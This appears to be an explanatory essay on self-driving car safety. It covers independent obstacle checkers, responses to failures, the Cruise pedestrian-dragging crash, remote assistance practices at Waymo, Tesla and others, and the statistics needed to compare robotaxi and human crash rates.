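Neural networks usually detect an object and classify it in one step, so a classification problem can make the car miss the object. Bansal and colleagues separate the two steps with a checker that uses a conventional algorithm to group lidar measurements into solid objects without identifying them. Engineers can state in advance what the checker will detect and under what conditions. In simulator tests with Baidu's Apollo driving software, it protected the car against missed obstacles as long as those conditions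 held.

The Tempe crash shows what such a checker could contribute. Uber's software lost track of Elaine Herzberg's movement whenever it reclassified her, but the checker would not have needed to classify her. At 1.5 seconds before impact, she was partly in the car's lane and the car was about 28 metres away. With the braking force and delay assumed earlier, it needed about 26 metres to stop. A checker that braked at that moment could have narrowly prevented the collision, but every further tenth of a second of delay would have added almost two metres to the stopping distance. The checker would have done nothing earlier, while she was walking towards the lane, unless it could predict her path.

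### False alarms and shared sensors

A checker that brakes for any solid object will sometimes brake when nothing is there. If it checks the road ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour, and wrongly reports an obstacle once in a million checks, the car will brake hard for no reason about once every 28 hours. The developer could require three reports in a row before the car brakes. This would remove most false alarms but add a delay of 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels more than five metres. Uber faced the same trade-off and chose a one-second delay.

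Bansal and colleagues regard unnecessary interventions as harming performance but not safety. That may be true in their simulator, but on a busy motorway a sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision. *Architecting Safety Supervisors* warns that false positives may create new hazards and that a supervisor probably can't make up for every limit of the main channel's perception.

The checker also needs its own sensors. If both programs use the same lidar and spray hides a trailer from it, neither will detect the trailer, however carefully engineers have verified the checker. *Architecting Safety Supervisors* recommends giving the checker a separate set of highly reliable sensors. Extra sensors cost money, though, and heavy spray might affect them as well.

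Waymo also has a checker, but it is more complex than these research designs. A separate program checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls it a "hard backstop", but also says it is based on AI. Engineers therefore can't verify it in the way Bansal and colleagues intend, although it may recognise more kinds of danger than a short list of rules could.

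It is also unclear how independent the checker is. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the model that generates the car's path also produces signals the car uses to validate it. If the model fails to detect a trailer, a checker that depended on those signals could approve a path straight through it. The checker may have other inputs, and the independent collision-avoidance systems could still brake.

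### How a car detects that it is leaving its domain

Many problems develop slowly enough for the car to avoid an emergency. If its map shows that the approved area ends in two kilometres, it can plan a route that stays inside. Weather is harder because a developer has to turn a phrase like "no heavy fog" into something the car can measure. For example, the car could measure how far away its lidar first detects objects already on its map. If the lidar normally detects a road sign at 150 metres but now detects it only at 40, visibility has fallen.

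The car may not have to stop right away. *Architecting Safety Supervisors* gives the example of a car that drives more conservatively for a short time when its cameras face direct sunlight. Suppose the car in the fog example can brake at 5 m/s² on the wet road and takes half a second to react. It can stop within 40 metres if it slows to about 64 km/h. If the fog thickens further, the car may have to drive so slowly to be able to stop in time that it risks being hit from behind, and it should then leave the road.

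Construction zones are difficult because a road can change after Waymo has mapped it. Waymo treats the map as one input among several, so its sensors can pick up a detour or a temporary stop sign. But the software still has to recognise that a row of cones closes the road, and the 2026 recall shows that it didn't always. If the software misinterprets the evidence that the car has reached the end of its operating domain, the car can't respond to that change.

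### Stop, pull over or drive on

Once the car detects a problem, it has to choose where to go. In Waymo's 2016 account, low tyre pressure is minor enough for the car to keep driving, but a failed laser sensor is serious enough for it to stop or pull over. Let's Talk Self-Driving's *What ifs* adds that the response depends partly on the type of road. The table shows how a designer might match the response to what the car can still do; the examples after the first are hypothetical.

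| Problem | What the car can still do | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly low tyre pressure | Drive normally | Finish the trip |
| One of two computers fails on a motorway without a shoulder | Drive normally, but with no spare | Drive to the next exit |
| A side sensor fails on a city street | Detect objects ahead but not on one side | Pull over on the side it can still monitor |
| All forward sensors fail | Steer and brake along a path planned before the failure | Stop in its lane |

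Stopping immediately is often the simplest response, but not always the safest. *Architecting Safety Supervisors* lists the left lane of a motorway and a tunnel as places where stopping could be very risky. If a computer fails two minutes from the next exit, the car can compare the risk of another failure on the way with the risk of being hit while stopped. In the earlier example, the remaining channel has about a one in 300,000 chance of failing within two minutes. If a car stopped in a motorway lane has a one in 1,000 chance of being hit (another invented figure), it should drive on to the exit. Allowing two minutes instead of ten seconds raises the rate of independent double failures to about seven per ten billion hours, still well within the ASIL D target.

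The answer changes if the first computer failed because coolant is leaking. The second may then overheat within minutes, and a one in 100 chance of it failing on the way would be worse than stopping at once. So the car needs to diagnose why the first computer failed before it can choose well between stopping and driving on. If it can't, the designer has to decide whether stopping needlessly or driving on with a computer about to fail would be less dangerous on that kind of road.

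### The Cruise crash

A robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, made the wrong choice in a crash in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023. A human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which had nobody on board. The Nissan's driver fled. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from outside investigations that Cruise commissioned.

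| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit the woman at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She entered the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software sent commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, and its software misread this as a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stopped |
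| 1.83 | It began to pull over with her trapped underneath |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel began to spin because her body resisted the movement |
| 5.8 | The software reacted to the wheel slip and began to slow the car |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stopped for good |

The car had dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She was seriously injured but survived. If the car had not reacted to wheel slip, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

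The robotaxi started moving again 0.05 seconds after it stopped because its plan for reaching a minimal risk condition was to pull over. That would have been reasonable after a light side impact, since it clears the lane. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, found that the software had misjudged where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was. These errors led the car to continue instead of making an emergency stop, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

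Exponent found no hardware or software failure, and Koopman treats the case as a functional insufficiency. He also points out that a minimal risk condition, despite its name, doesn't guarantee the lowest possible risk. In this case, the robotaxi increased the danger by moving to a place its designers considered safer.

The parts of the system that worked were fairly simple. Before the impact, the software had trouble tracking the woman as a pedestrian, but it still braked because it detected something in the road ahead. This is some evidence for checking for obstacles without first identifying them. After the impact, the car dragged her until a spinning wheel caused it to stop, although a camera on its left side had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time.

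The software could also have done better before the crash. It would have avoided the woman completely if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. It could have anticipated the danger even earlier, because 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, her predicted path and the Nissan's were consistent with a collision. The software was tracking both but didn't account for a possible collision between them. Koopman concludes that good sensors and fast reactions make safety possible but don't guarantee it, because the software also has to interpret what is happening.

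California's vehicle regulator suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose that the car had moved after the impact. In a report that Cruise (2024) filed with another state regulator, the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that staff had played or tried to play the full video at early meetings with officials. Connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it properly, and the staff didn't point out the dragging.

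A human backstop might well have prevented the second movement. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. But a rule that a car must never move after a collision would create other dangers, such as when the car has stopped on a railway crossing. A developer could instead have the car stay where it is whenever it loses track of a person nearby, and move only once it has good evidence that nobody is underneath. Koopman argues that in this crash the car should at least have waited for the remote assistance team to approve any further movement. The team connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then.

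## Does remote assistance bring the human backstop back?

Other companies besides Cruise have kept remote staff on call for driverless cars. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked seven of them what their remote staff do. Their replies help show whether the human backstop has disappeared or only moved from the driver's seat to an office.

Remote staff are a backstop only if the car can't stay safe while it waits for them. If it can, they just help it finish its trip.

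### Advice, monitoring and remote driving

Three arrangements often go under the name of remote assistance.

| Arrangement | Who notices the problem? | Who drives? | Does safety depend on a timely human answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | The software | The software | No, if the car can stay safe while it waits |
| Continuous remote monitoring | The remote person | The software, until the person intervenes | Yes, if the design counts on the person to notice errors |
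| Remote driving | The software or a person | The remote person | Yes, whenever the car is moving |

Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, uses the first arrangement. A lorry that meets an unusual road closure can ask a specialist in Texas or Pennsylvania, who suggests what to do but cannot steer, brake or accelerate. Interiano (2026) adds in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that a lorry has to stay safe even if no specialist answers, for example by pulling off the motorway.

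Someone who watches a live video feed for the software's mistakes does the supervising driver's job under worse conditions. They see only what the cameras show, slightly late, and can't feel the car swerve. None of the seven companies told Markey that it relies on remote staff to catch mistakes this way. Zoox, a robotaxi company, does monitor its fleet, but said its staff are not "in the loop" until a car requests help. This kind of monitoring may only help staff notice, for example, a car that has been stuck for ten minutes.

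### How Waymo and Tesla use remote staff

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 cars. The fleet drives more than four million miles a week. If the cars average 20 mph, about 1,200 are moving at a typical moment, or 17 for each agent. Nobody could supervise 17 cars in traffic at once, so the staffing fits Waymo's statement that its agents answer questions and do not watch the cars continuously.

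Some of the questions Waymo's software sends to remote agents are simple, such as whether the cabin is clean, while others concern a path around an obstacle. Waymo told Markey in its letter that agents answer in seconds on average, that the software keeps driving while it waits, and that it resolves the vast majority of its questions before the agent replies. The software can also reject the advice. In one Waymo video, an agent suggests a route and the car waits to take it because a cyclist is about to cross.

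Tesla, which has run a robotaxi service in Austin since June 2025, gives its staff more control over the car. In its reply, Tesla describes direct control as a last resort, for moving a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. An operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph.

UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which relays an analysis by Electrek, lists five collisions that happened after a remote operator took over. In July 2025, a robotaxi in Austin would not move forward, and the safety operator on board asked for help. The remote operator accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. Another car hit a construction barricade at 9 mph in January 2026, and a third hit a tree stump in Houston in May. In August, one car touched a parked SUV at about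 0.4 mph and another touched a dumpster at about 1 mph. According to Electrek (2026), the Houston crash report was the first in which Tesla listed the driver as remote.

We can't calculate a crash rate from these crashes, because Tesla has not disclosed how often its operators take over. Operators also get the difficult cases, where the software could not continue. The speed limit reduces the harm they can do, since a car at 10 mph has about a sixth of the kinetic energy it has at 25 mph. But in the fence crash, the car was standing still under the software's control before the operator drove it into the fence. While operators are driving, safety depends on them as much as it depends on the driver of an ordinary car.

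### How far the car travels during the delay

A remote person works with old information. Waymo gives a median delay of 150 milliseconds in one direction for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. A picture has to reach the agent and an answer has to come back, so the round trip from an American centre takes about 300 milliseconds. At 25 mph, a car covers 11.2 metres a second:

11.2 m/s × 0.3 s ≈ 3.4 m

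The car has moved that far before we allow any time for the person to understand the picture and respond.

Suppose a child steps into the road 12 metres ahead. With the braking force and delay assumed for the Tempe crash, a car that brakes by itself needs about 10 metres to stop. If it waits for a remote agent who takes one second to react, it travels 14.5 metres before braking, so it hits the child at full speed. Waymo accordingly states that its remote agents play no part in avoiding collisions.

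A crash near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026 illustrates that division of work. According to the NTSB, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked, hit a child who reported minor injuries, and stopped almost immediately. A remote agent became involved only after the car had stopped, calling the emergency services and later directing the car to the kerb.

The delay matters much less if the car is standing still, but the traffic around it keeps moving. A cyclist riding at 15 mph covers about 20 metres in three seconds, so a gap the agent saw may have closed by the time the advice arrives. The software has to check the road again before it acts, as it did in Waymo's video.

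### What the senator found out

Senator Edward J. Markey's office published the results on 31 March 2026 in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which compares the delays that the companies reported. The last column below applies the calculation above to those delays.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Distance travelled in a round trip at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 2.2–3.1 m |
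| Waymo, American centres | 150 ms | 3.4 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 4.5 m |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | 4.2 m |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | 5.6 m |

Zoox reported a worst-case delay of 333 milliseconds and May Mobility reported 500 milliseconds, while Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Markey's staff conclude that each company has in effect set its own safety threshold, since no federal standard exists.

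They also cite research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledge that nobody has established a limit for remote advice. The figure would matter most for Tesla, whose staff drive cars remotely. For Waymo, moving an agent from the Philippines to Michigan would save about 0.2 seconds on an answer that takes several seconds.

None of the seven companies disclosed how often its remote staff step in. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well the software drives. May Mobility replied that companies count differently, so comparisons could mislead. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% by 2026, as its software got better at going around them. This change in share does not show whether the total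 number of remote interactions fell.

This is a political document by Senator Markey, who wants federal rules. It relies on what the companies chose to tell him, and his staff tested no cars. His staff also treat cars pulling over when they lose their connection as a sign that the cars depend on timely advice. That inference is weak, because a car that can pull over without advice needs people to continue its trip, but not to be safe. The staff are more convincing when they add that this assumes the car really can pull over unaided.

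Miller (2026), in *Normalize talking about the human–AV partnership*, objects to the idea that Waymo admitted something shameful when its safety chief told a Senate hearing that some agents work in the Philippines. He is right that using remote staff is not evidence of fraud. The companies' secrecy is still a problem, although the frequency of requests would not be enough to show whether the cars need a human backstop. A car that asks for help a hundred times a day while safely parked does not need one, but a car does need one if it asks only once a year, at motorway speed, and crashes when nobody replies. Outsiders would learn more from knowing how many requests come from moving cars, what the cars do when nobody replies, and how often the advice is wrong.

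### A wrong answer in Austin

All seven companies told Markey that their software would not follow dangerous advice. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts of a case in Austin, Texas, that tests that claim.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did, and nobody crashed.

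Markey's staff ask whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection caused the mistake. The agent was in Novi, Michigan, so overseas staffing can't explain it. A lag of a fraction of a second also seems unlikely to have caused it, since the stop arms were still extended after the agent replied. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

The Austin case shows a limit to relying on the car to reject bad advice. When an agent proposes a path and the car detects a cyclist on it, the car has its own evidence that the advice is bad. In Austin, the software queried the agent about a fact it couldn't determine confidently, so it had little to check the answer against. It could presumably still have braked for a child who ran into the road, but drivers have to wait for a school bus so that a child's safety doesn't depend on last-second braking.

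The car did not need a quick reply either, because it had stopped and could have stayed there until the bus drove on. The agent was therefore not a backstop in the sense used so far, but the agent's mistake removed a protection that the software had already provided. A developer has to count such errors separately, like crashes that drivers cause by overriding correct software. Asking a second agent might help, but both would see the same camera images and might misread them in the same way. Waymo could instead require the car to wait whenever it detects what may be active signals, though this would cause some needless delays.

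Remote advice probably explains only part of Waymo's trouble with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a software fault that made cars set off too soon after stopping for a bus. Waymo updated 3,067 vehicles a month before the Austin agent's mistake. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the update. The number of violations that followed an agent's answer is not public.

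In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance, including training and daily operations, and confirmed that it followed the industry's recommended practice. That practice leaves the driving to the software, as was the case in Austin. Such an audit can confirm whether the software is driving without establishing how often the remote agents are right.

### When every car asks at once

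Seventy agents may be enough on an ordinary day, when cars run into difficulty at different times. But on 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but it sometimes requested confirmation from an agent that it was safe to go. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and that a spike in these requests caused a backlog. Some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion.

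This was a common-cause failure, because the power cut both made the cars need help and left the staff unable to give it promptly. In such a failure, requests queue up quickly. In an invented example, 20 agents each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. They can keep up with 30 requests a minute, but if a power cut doubles that to 60, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait five minutes. An average response time measured on normal days would not reflect such delays.

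Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, points out that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if remote assistance handles each car as a separate case.

Waymo eventually paused its service in the area, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It has since given the cars information about regional power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively, and promised to improve its emergency planning and training for first responders. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was new, and is now adapting them to its larger fleet.

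Fewer requests mean a shorter queue, but they also mean fewer human checks on the software's decisions. Little is lost if agents almost always confirmed what the software had decided. But if they sometimes stopped a car from pulling out in front of someone, the software now has to avoid that mistake by itself. Waymo hasn't published how often agents changed the car's decision.

A single car can usually wait safely at a junction where the traffic lights are out, but hundreds of waiting cars can block an ambulance. Koopman, quoted in a news report carried by LexisNexis, argues that after a mishandled blackout regulators should demand proof that the company can handle an earthquake. An earthquake might bring down the mobile network as well as the power supply. The remote agents could not respond then, and the cars would have to clear the roads without them.

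### Where a stopped car can't wait

If a car stops partly in a fast motorway lane or on a railway crossing and can't leave by itself, whoever moves it is a backstop, even if they work in an office and aren't called a driver.

Waymo has prepared for one such case, in which a car stops on a fast road without getting fully onto the shoulder. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. Waymo told Markey in its letter that it had never used this tool outside training. It should seldom need the tool for now, because it suspended motorway driving across the United States in November 2026, after California barred its cars from motorways over the construction-zone incidents.

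A car that sticks out one metre into the lane has to move one metre sideways to clear it. If it travels at 20 degrees to the lane, it has to creep forward about three metres, which takes a little over three seconds at 2 mph. Most of the exposure to traffic comes earlier, while the car waits for an agent with the right training to become free, look at the scene and decide. Waymo would need to know the longest of these waits as well as the average, and what the traffic behind is likely to do in the meantime.

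Tesla's direct control serves a similar purpose, since the company says it is needed to promptly move a car in a "compromising position". In a narrow alley, the car can wait for an employee to arrive and the remote operator only saves time, but on a railway crossing, even with the 10 mph limit, safety depends on a working connection and an operator who answers quickly and drives well through a camera.

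## How can anyone show that relying on the human, or removing them, is safe?

Developers usually test a car for many miles with a safety operator on board before removing the operator. These tests measure the safety of the software and the operator together. If the pair completes a million miles without a crash, the software may have made no dangerous errors, or it may have made 200 that the operator corrected. Such a record can justify keeping the operator, but to justify removing them, the developer has to find out what the software would have done alone.

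### Finding errors that caused no crash

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, describes how engineers usually work out, after a test operator takes control, what the car would have done otherwise and whether it would have crashed.

Engineers can use simulation to estimate what would have happened if the human operator had not intervened. Suppose an operator brakes for a cyclist. The engineers recreate the scene, leave out the operator's braking and let the software carry on. The result depends partly on how the simulated cyclist behaves, because the real one was reacting to a car that braked. In a simple replay, the cyclist follows the recorded path whatever the car does. Waymo considers this insufficient and uses simulations in which other road users respond to the car. Engineers then have to decide how quickly these simulated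 road users react. If 1,000 simulated interventions lead to 10 collisions when road users are assumed to react quickly and 30 when they are assumed to react slowly, the estimate of the software's error rate varies threefold.

Like the MIT study of Tesla drivers, this method leaves out errors that the person in the car missed, so the developer also has to search recordings of apparently uneventful drives. Waymo uses an AI program called the Waymo Critic to look for bad driving in its road miles and simulations.

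A second observer can also help estimate how many errors remain hidden. Suppose an operator corrects 90 dangerous errors, and a program reviewing the same drives flags 60, of which the operator had corrected 45, or 75%. If the operator caught 75% of all dangerous errors, there were 120 in total. The program found 15 of the 30 that the operator missed, which leaves 15 that neither found.

Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the two observers miss things independently, so if glare hides errors from both, the true number is higher than the estimate. The program also has to evaluate the path the software planned, because an operator's correction changes the path the car takes.

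### How many miles are enough?

Even with nobody on board, a car that has never had a serious crash may just have been lucky. Suppose its true rate is F crashes per mile. The chance of driving n miles without a crash is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−Fn) when F is small. As with the controllability tests, the upper limit with 95% confidence is the rate at which a perfect record would happen only 5% of the time:

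e^(−Fn) = 0.05, so Fn ≈ 3 and F ≈ 3/n

After three million miles without a crash, for example, the developer can claim a rate below one per million miles.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to the American death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles:

n ≈ 3 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles for human drivers, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate.

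These distances assume a perfect record. With one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim, and with two, about 580 million. Showing an improvement over human drivers requires even more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if automated cars caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, the fleet would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it.

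Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo's safety data page. That is not enough to show that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers, who would average about three deaths over that distance at the national rate. By RAND's calculation, even a record with no deaths would have to cover 275 million miles. Waymo's record includes a death if crashes count regardless of fault. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car.

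The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets because it includes rural roads, lorries and motorcycles. Waymo does not yet report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles to detect a difference in the areas where it operates.

Developers can supplement the mileage by simulating past fatal crashes. Waymo reconstructed crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about human mistakes, but it can't show how often the software would cause a fatal crash that no human driver would.

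### Waymo's record on injury crashes

Injuries are common enough for a direct comparison. Waymo's results to June 2026 cover five metropolitan areas and count crashes regardless of fault.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
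| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding motorways. Waymo's researchers give more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be misleading in both cities.

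The researchers also raise the human benchmark for injuries because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. The 32% is a national estimate, and reporting may differ between cities. Without the adjustment, the benchmark would fall to about 2.56 and Waymo's reduction to 74%, which is still large.

The serious-injury result is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had. With so few crashes, chance could have affected the exact percentage, but a rough calculation still puts the reduction at 85% or more.

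David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, a transport research programme, still thought in early 2026 that nobody knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Much depends on which human trip counts as equivalent. Waymo's benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, but a passenger may be choosing between a robotaxi and a sober professional in a new car. Waymo knows of no public data for comparing its robotaxis with taxi or ride-hailing drivers. Its benchmark also does not adjust for the time of day.

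A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses the age of the cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference in claims.

Waymo chose the method, but the method builds on peer-reviewed papers, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculations. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than typical drivers on the same city streets. The evidence that they have fewer than sober, attentive drivers is weaker, and the data do not cover motorways or snow. Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody, such as a Waymo car passing a school bus in Austin.

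The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169, and these made up nearly half of all their injury crashes. The published totals don't show which vehicle hit the other, so we can't tell from them whether unexpected braking by Waymo's cars contributed.

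### Old miles and new software

The 271 million miles do not all come from the same software. Lorenzo Strigini, who worked on the X-ray screening study, points out that the RAND argument assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a post on an engineering mailing list, quotes his comment.

Waymo combines the miles driven by different software versions because splitting them would leave too few to judge each one. Suppose one version runs for a month and the fleet covers 17 million miles. Human drivers would average about 64 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo's cars about 11 at their past rate. A month is therefore enough to notice if a new version loses most of Waymo's advantage. But at the national rate, human drivers would average only 0.2 deaths over those miles, so a month without a death is almost no evidence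 about fatal crashes.

The earlier miles are still some evidence of the new version's safety if most of the software and hardware stays the same. The developer has to show what the update changed and test whether it caused new errors. Averages can hide such errors, because a version that drives worse around school buses but better almost everywhere else might still have a better average. Waymo evaluates each version against acceptance criteria before releasing it, so its confidence in a new version depends on those tests as well as on the fleet's past mileage.

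### What Tesla's figures measure

Tesla publishes separate figures for cars that their owners supervise and for its driverless robotaxis. *5 млн км без единой аварии, в 7 раз безопаснее человека* (2026), a Russian news report, repeats the claim that Full Self-Driving is seven times safer than human driving over more than 16 billion kilometres (about ten billion miles). Owners were supposed to be supervising throughout. Even if the comparison were fair, it would show that the owner and the software are safe together, not that the software could drive safely alone.

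The mix of roads also affects the average. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post by a critic of Tesla, reports that the share of these miles driven off motorways rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. It also reports that crashes with airbag deployments more than doubled on both kinds of road, and argues that crashes grew faster than mileage. More city driving can raise the overall crash rate even if the software stays the same, so we would need crash rates for each kind of road to tell whether the software got worse.

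Tesla's early robotaxi results looked much worse. The company reported 14 crashes in Austin in about eight months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The service started with a safety operator, which Tesla calls a safety monitor, in every car. Fortune (2026) estimates that the fleet had driven about 800,000 miles, which works out to one crash per 57,000 miles.

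How bad this is depends on what counts as a crash. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) puts the robotaxi rate at nearly nine times the human rate if people crash once per 500,000 miles. If the human figure includes unreported minor collisions, it rises to one crash per 200,000 miles, and the robotaxi rate is 3.5 times as high. The second comparison is fairer because robotaxi companies have to report even minor contact.

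The figure of nine also compares Tesla's crashed vehicles with a count of human crashes, although an average crash involves nearly two vehicles. American police recorded about 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, or roughly one per 500,000. According to Waymo's safety page, 3.3 vehicles crashed per million miles, or one per 300,000. A company's count of its own crashed vehicles should be compared with the rate for vehicles. By that comparison, Tesla's rate was about five times the human one, even before any adjustment for minor collisions.

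Tesla's first report on its driverless service covers 3.1 million miles between 22 January and 18 October 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026), Tesla recorded no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It estimated that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 crashes with airbag deployments and slightly more than 0.5 collisions with pedestrians or cyclists.

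If Tesla's benchmark is right, zero injury crashes where human drivers would have had 9.1 is good evidence of a lower rate, since the upper limit of three from the earlier formula is a third of the human figure. The airbag result is weaker evidence, because three is nearly three-quarters of 4.1. The pedestrian result shows almost nothing, because a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a better than even chance of hitting nobody. The 3.1 million miles driven are about a hundredth of the distance in the RAND calculation for deaths.

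However, the benchmark may not be right, because Tesla's robotaxis stay off motorways. The comparison is fair only if the human figure comes from equally slow streets. NHTSA is also examining reports that the cars exceeded speed limits near schools, and such speeding would not appear in a table of injuries.

### Crash reports with and without an operator

AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) counts 43 reports in NHTSA's file on Tesla's robotaxis. The median speed before the crash was 1 mph. Dividing those 43 crashes by Tesla's 3.1 million driverless miles would give a misleading crash rate, because the file includes cars with safety monitors, whose miles are not in Tesla's total.

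Eight of Tesla's reported crashes involve the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi. Four happened in the Austin service at 5 mph or less and injured nobody; one of those cars had a monitor aboard. In the other four, test drivers were supervising Cybercabs fitted with steering wheels. One of these cars was travelling at 53 mph on a motorway, and two of these four crashes caused minor injuries.

These crashes don't show that the drivers made the cars more dangerous. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, a Turkish report on the same crashes, notes that the two groups differed in where they drove as well as in who was driving. Nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles the test drivers covered. Tesla also withheld its written accounts of those four crashes, so readers can't tell whether the software made an error, the driver failed to correct one, or another motorist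 was at fault.

### How far Tesla's driverless service had come

Tesla began removing monitors from some Austin cars in January 2026. By late July it claimed 380,000 driverless miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that the total had passed one million by 3 September.

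Public rides in Cybercabs without steering wheels or pedals started in Austin that month. They reached Dallas on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). Tesla's October report also lists driverless miles in Houston and three Florida cities. In the San Francisco Bay Area, its cars still had a driver.

In mid-November, Tesla had 1,507 vehicles registered for driverless use in Texas and Waymo had 1,321. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) cautions that a registered car may not be carrying passengers.

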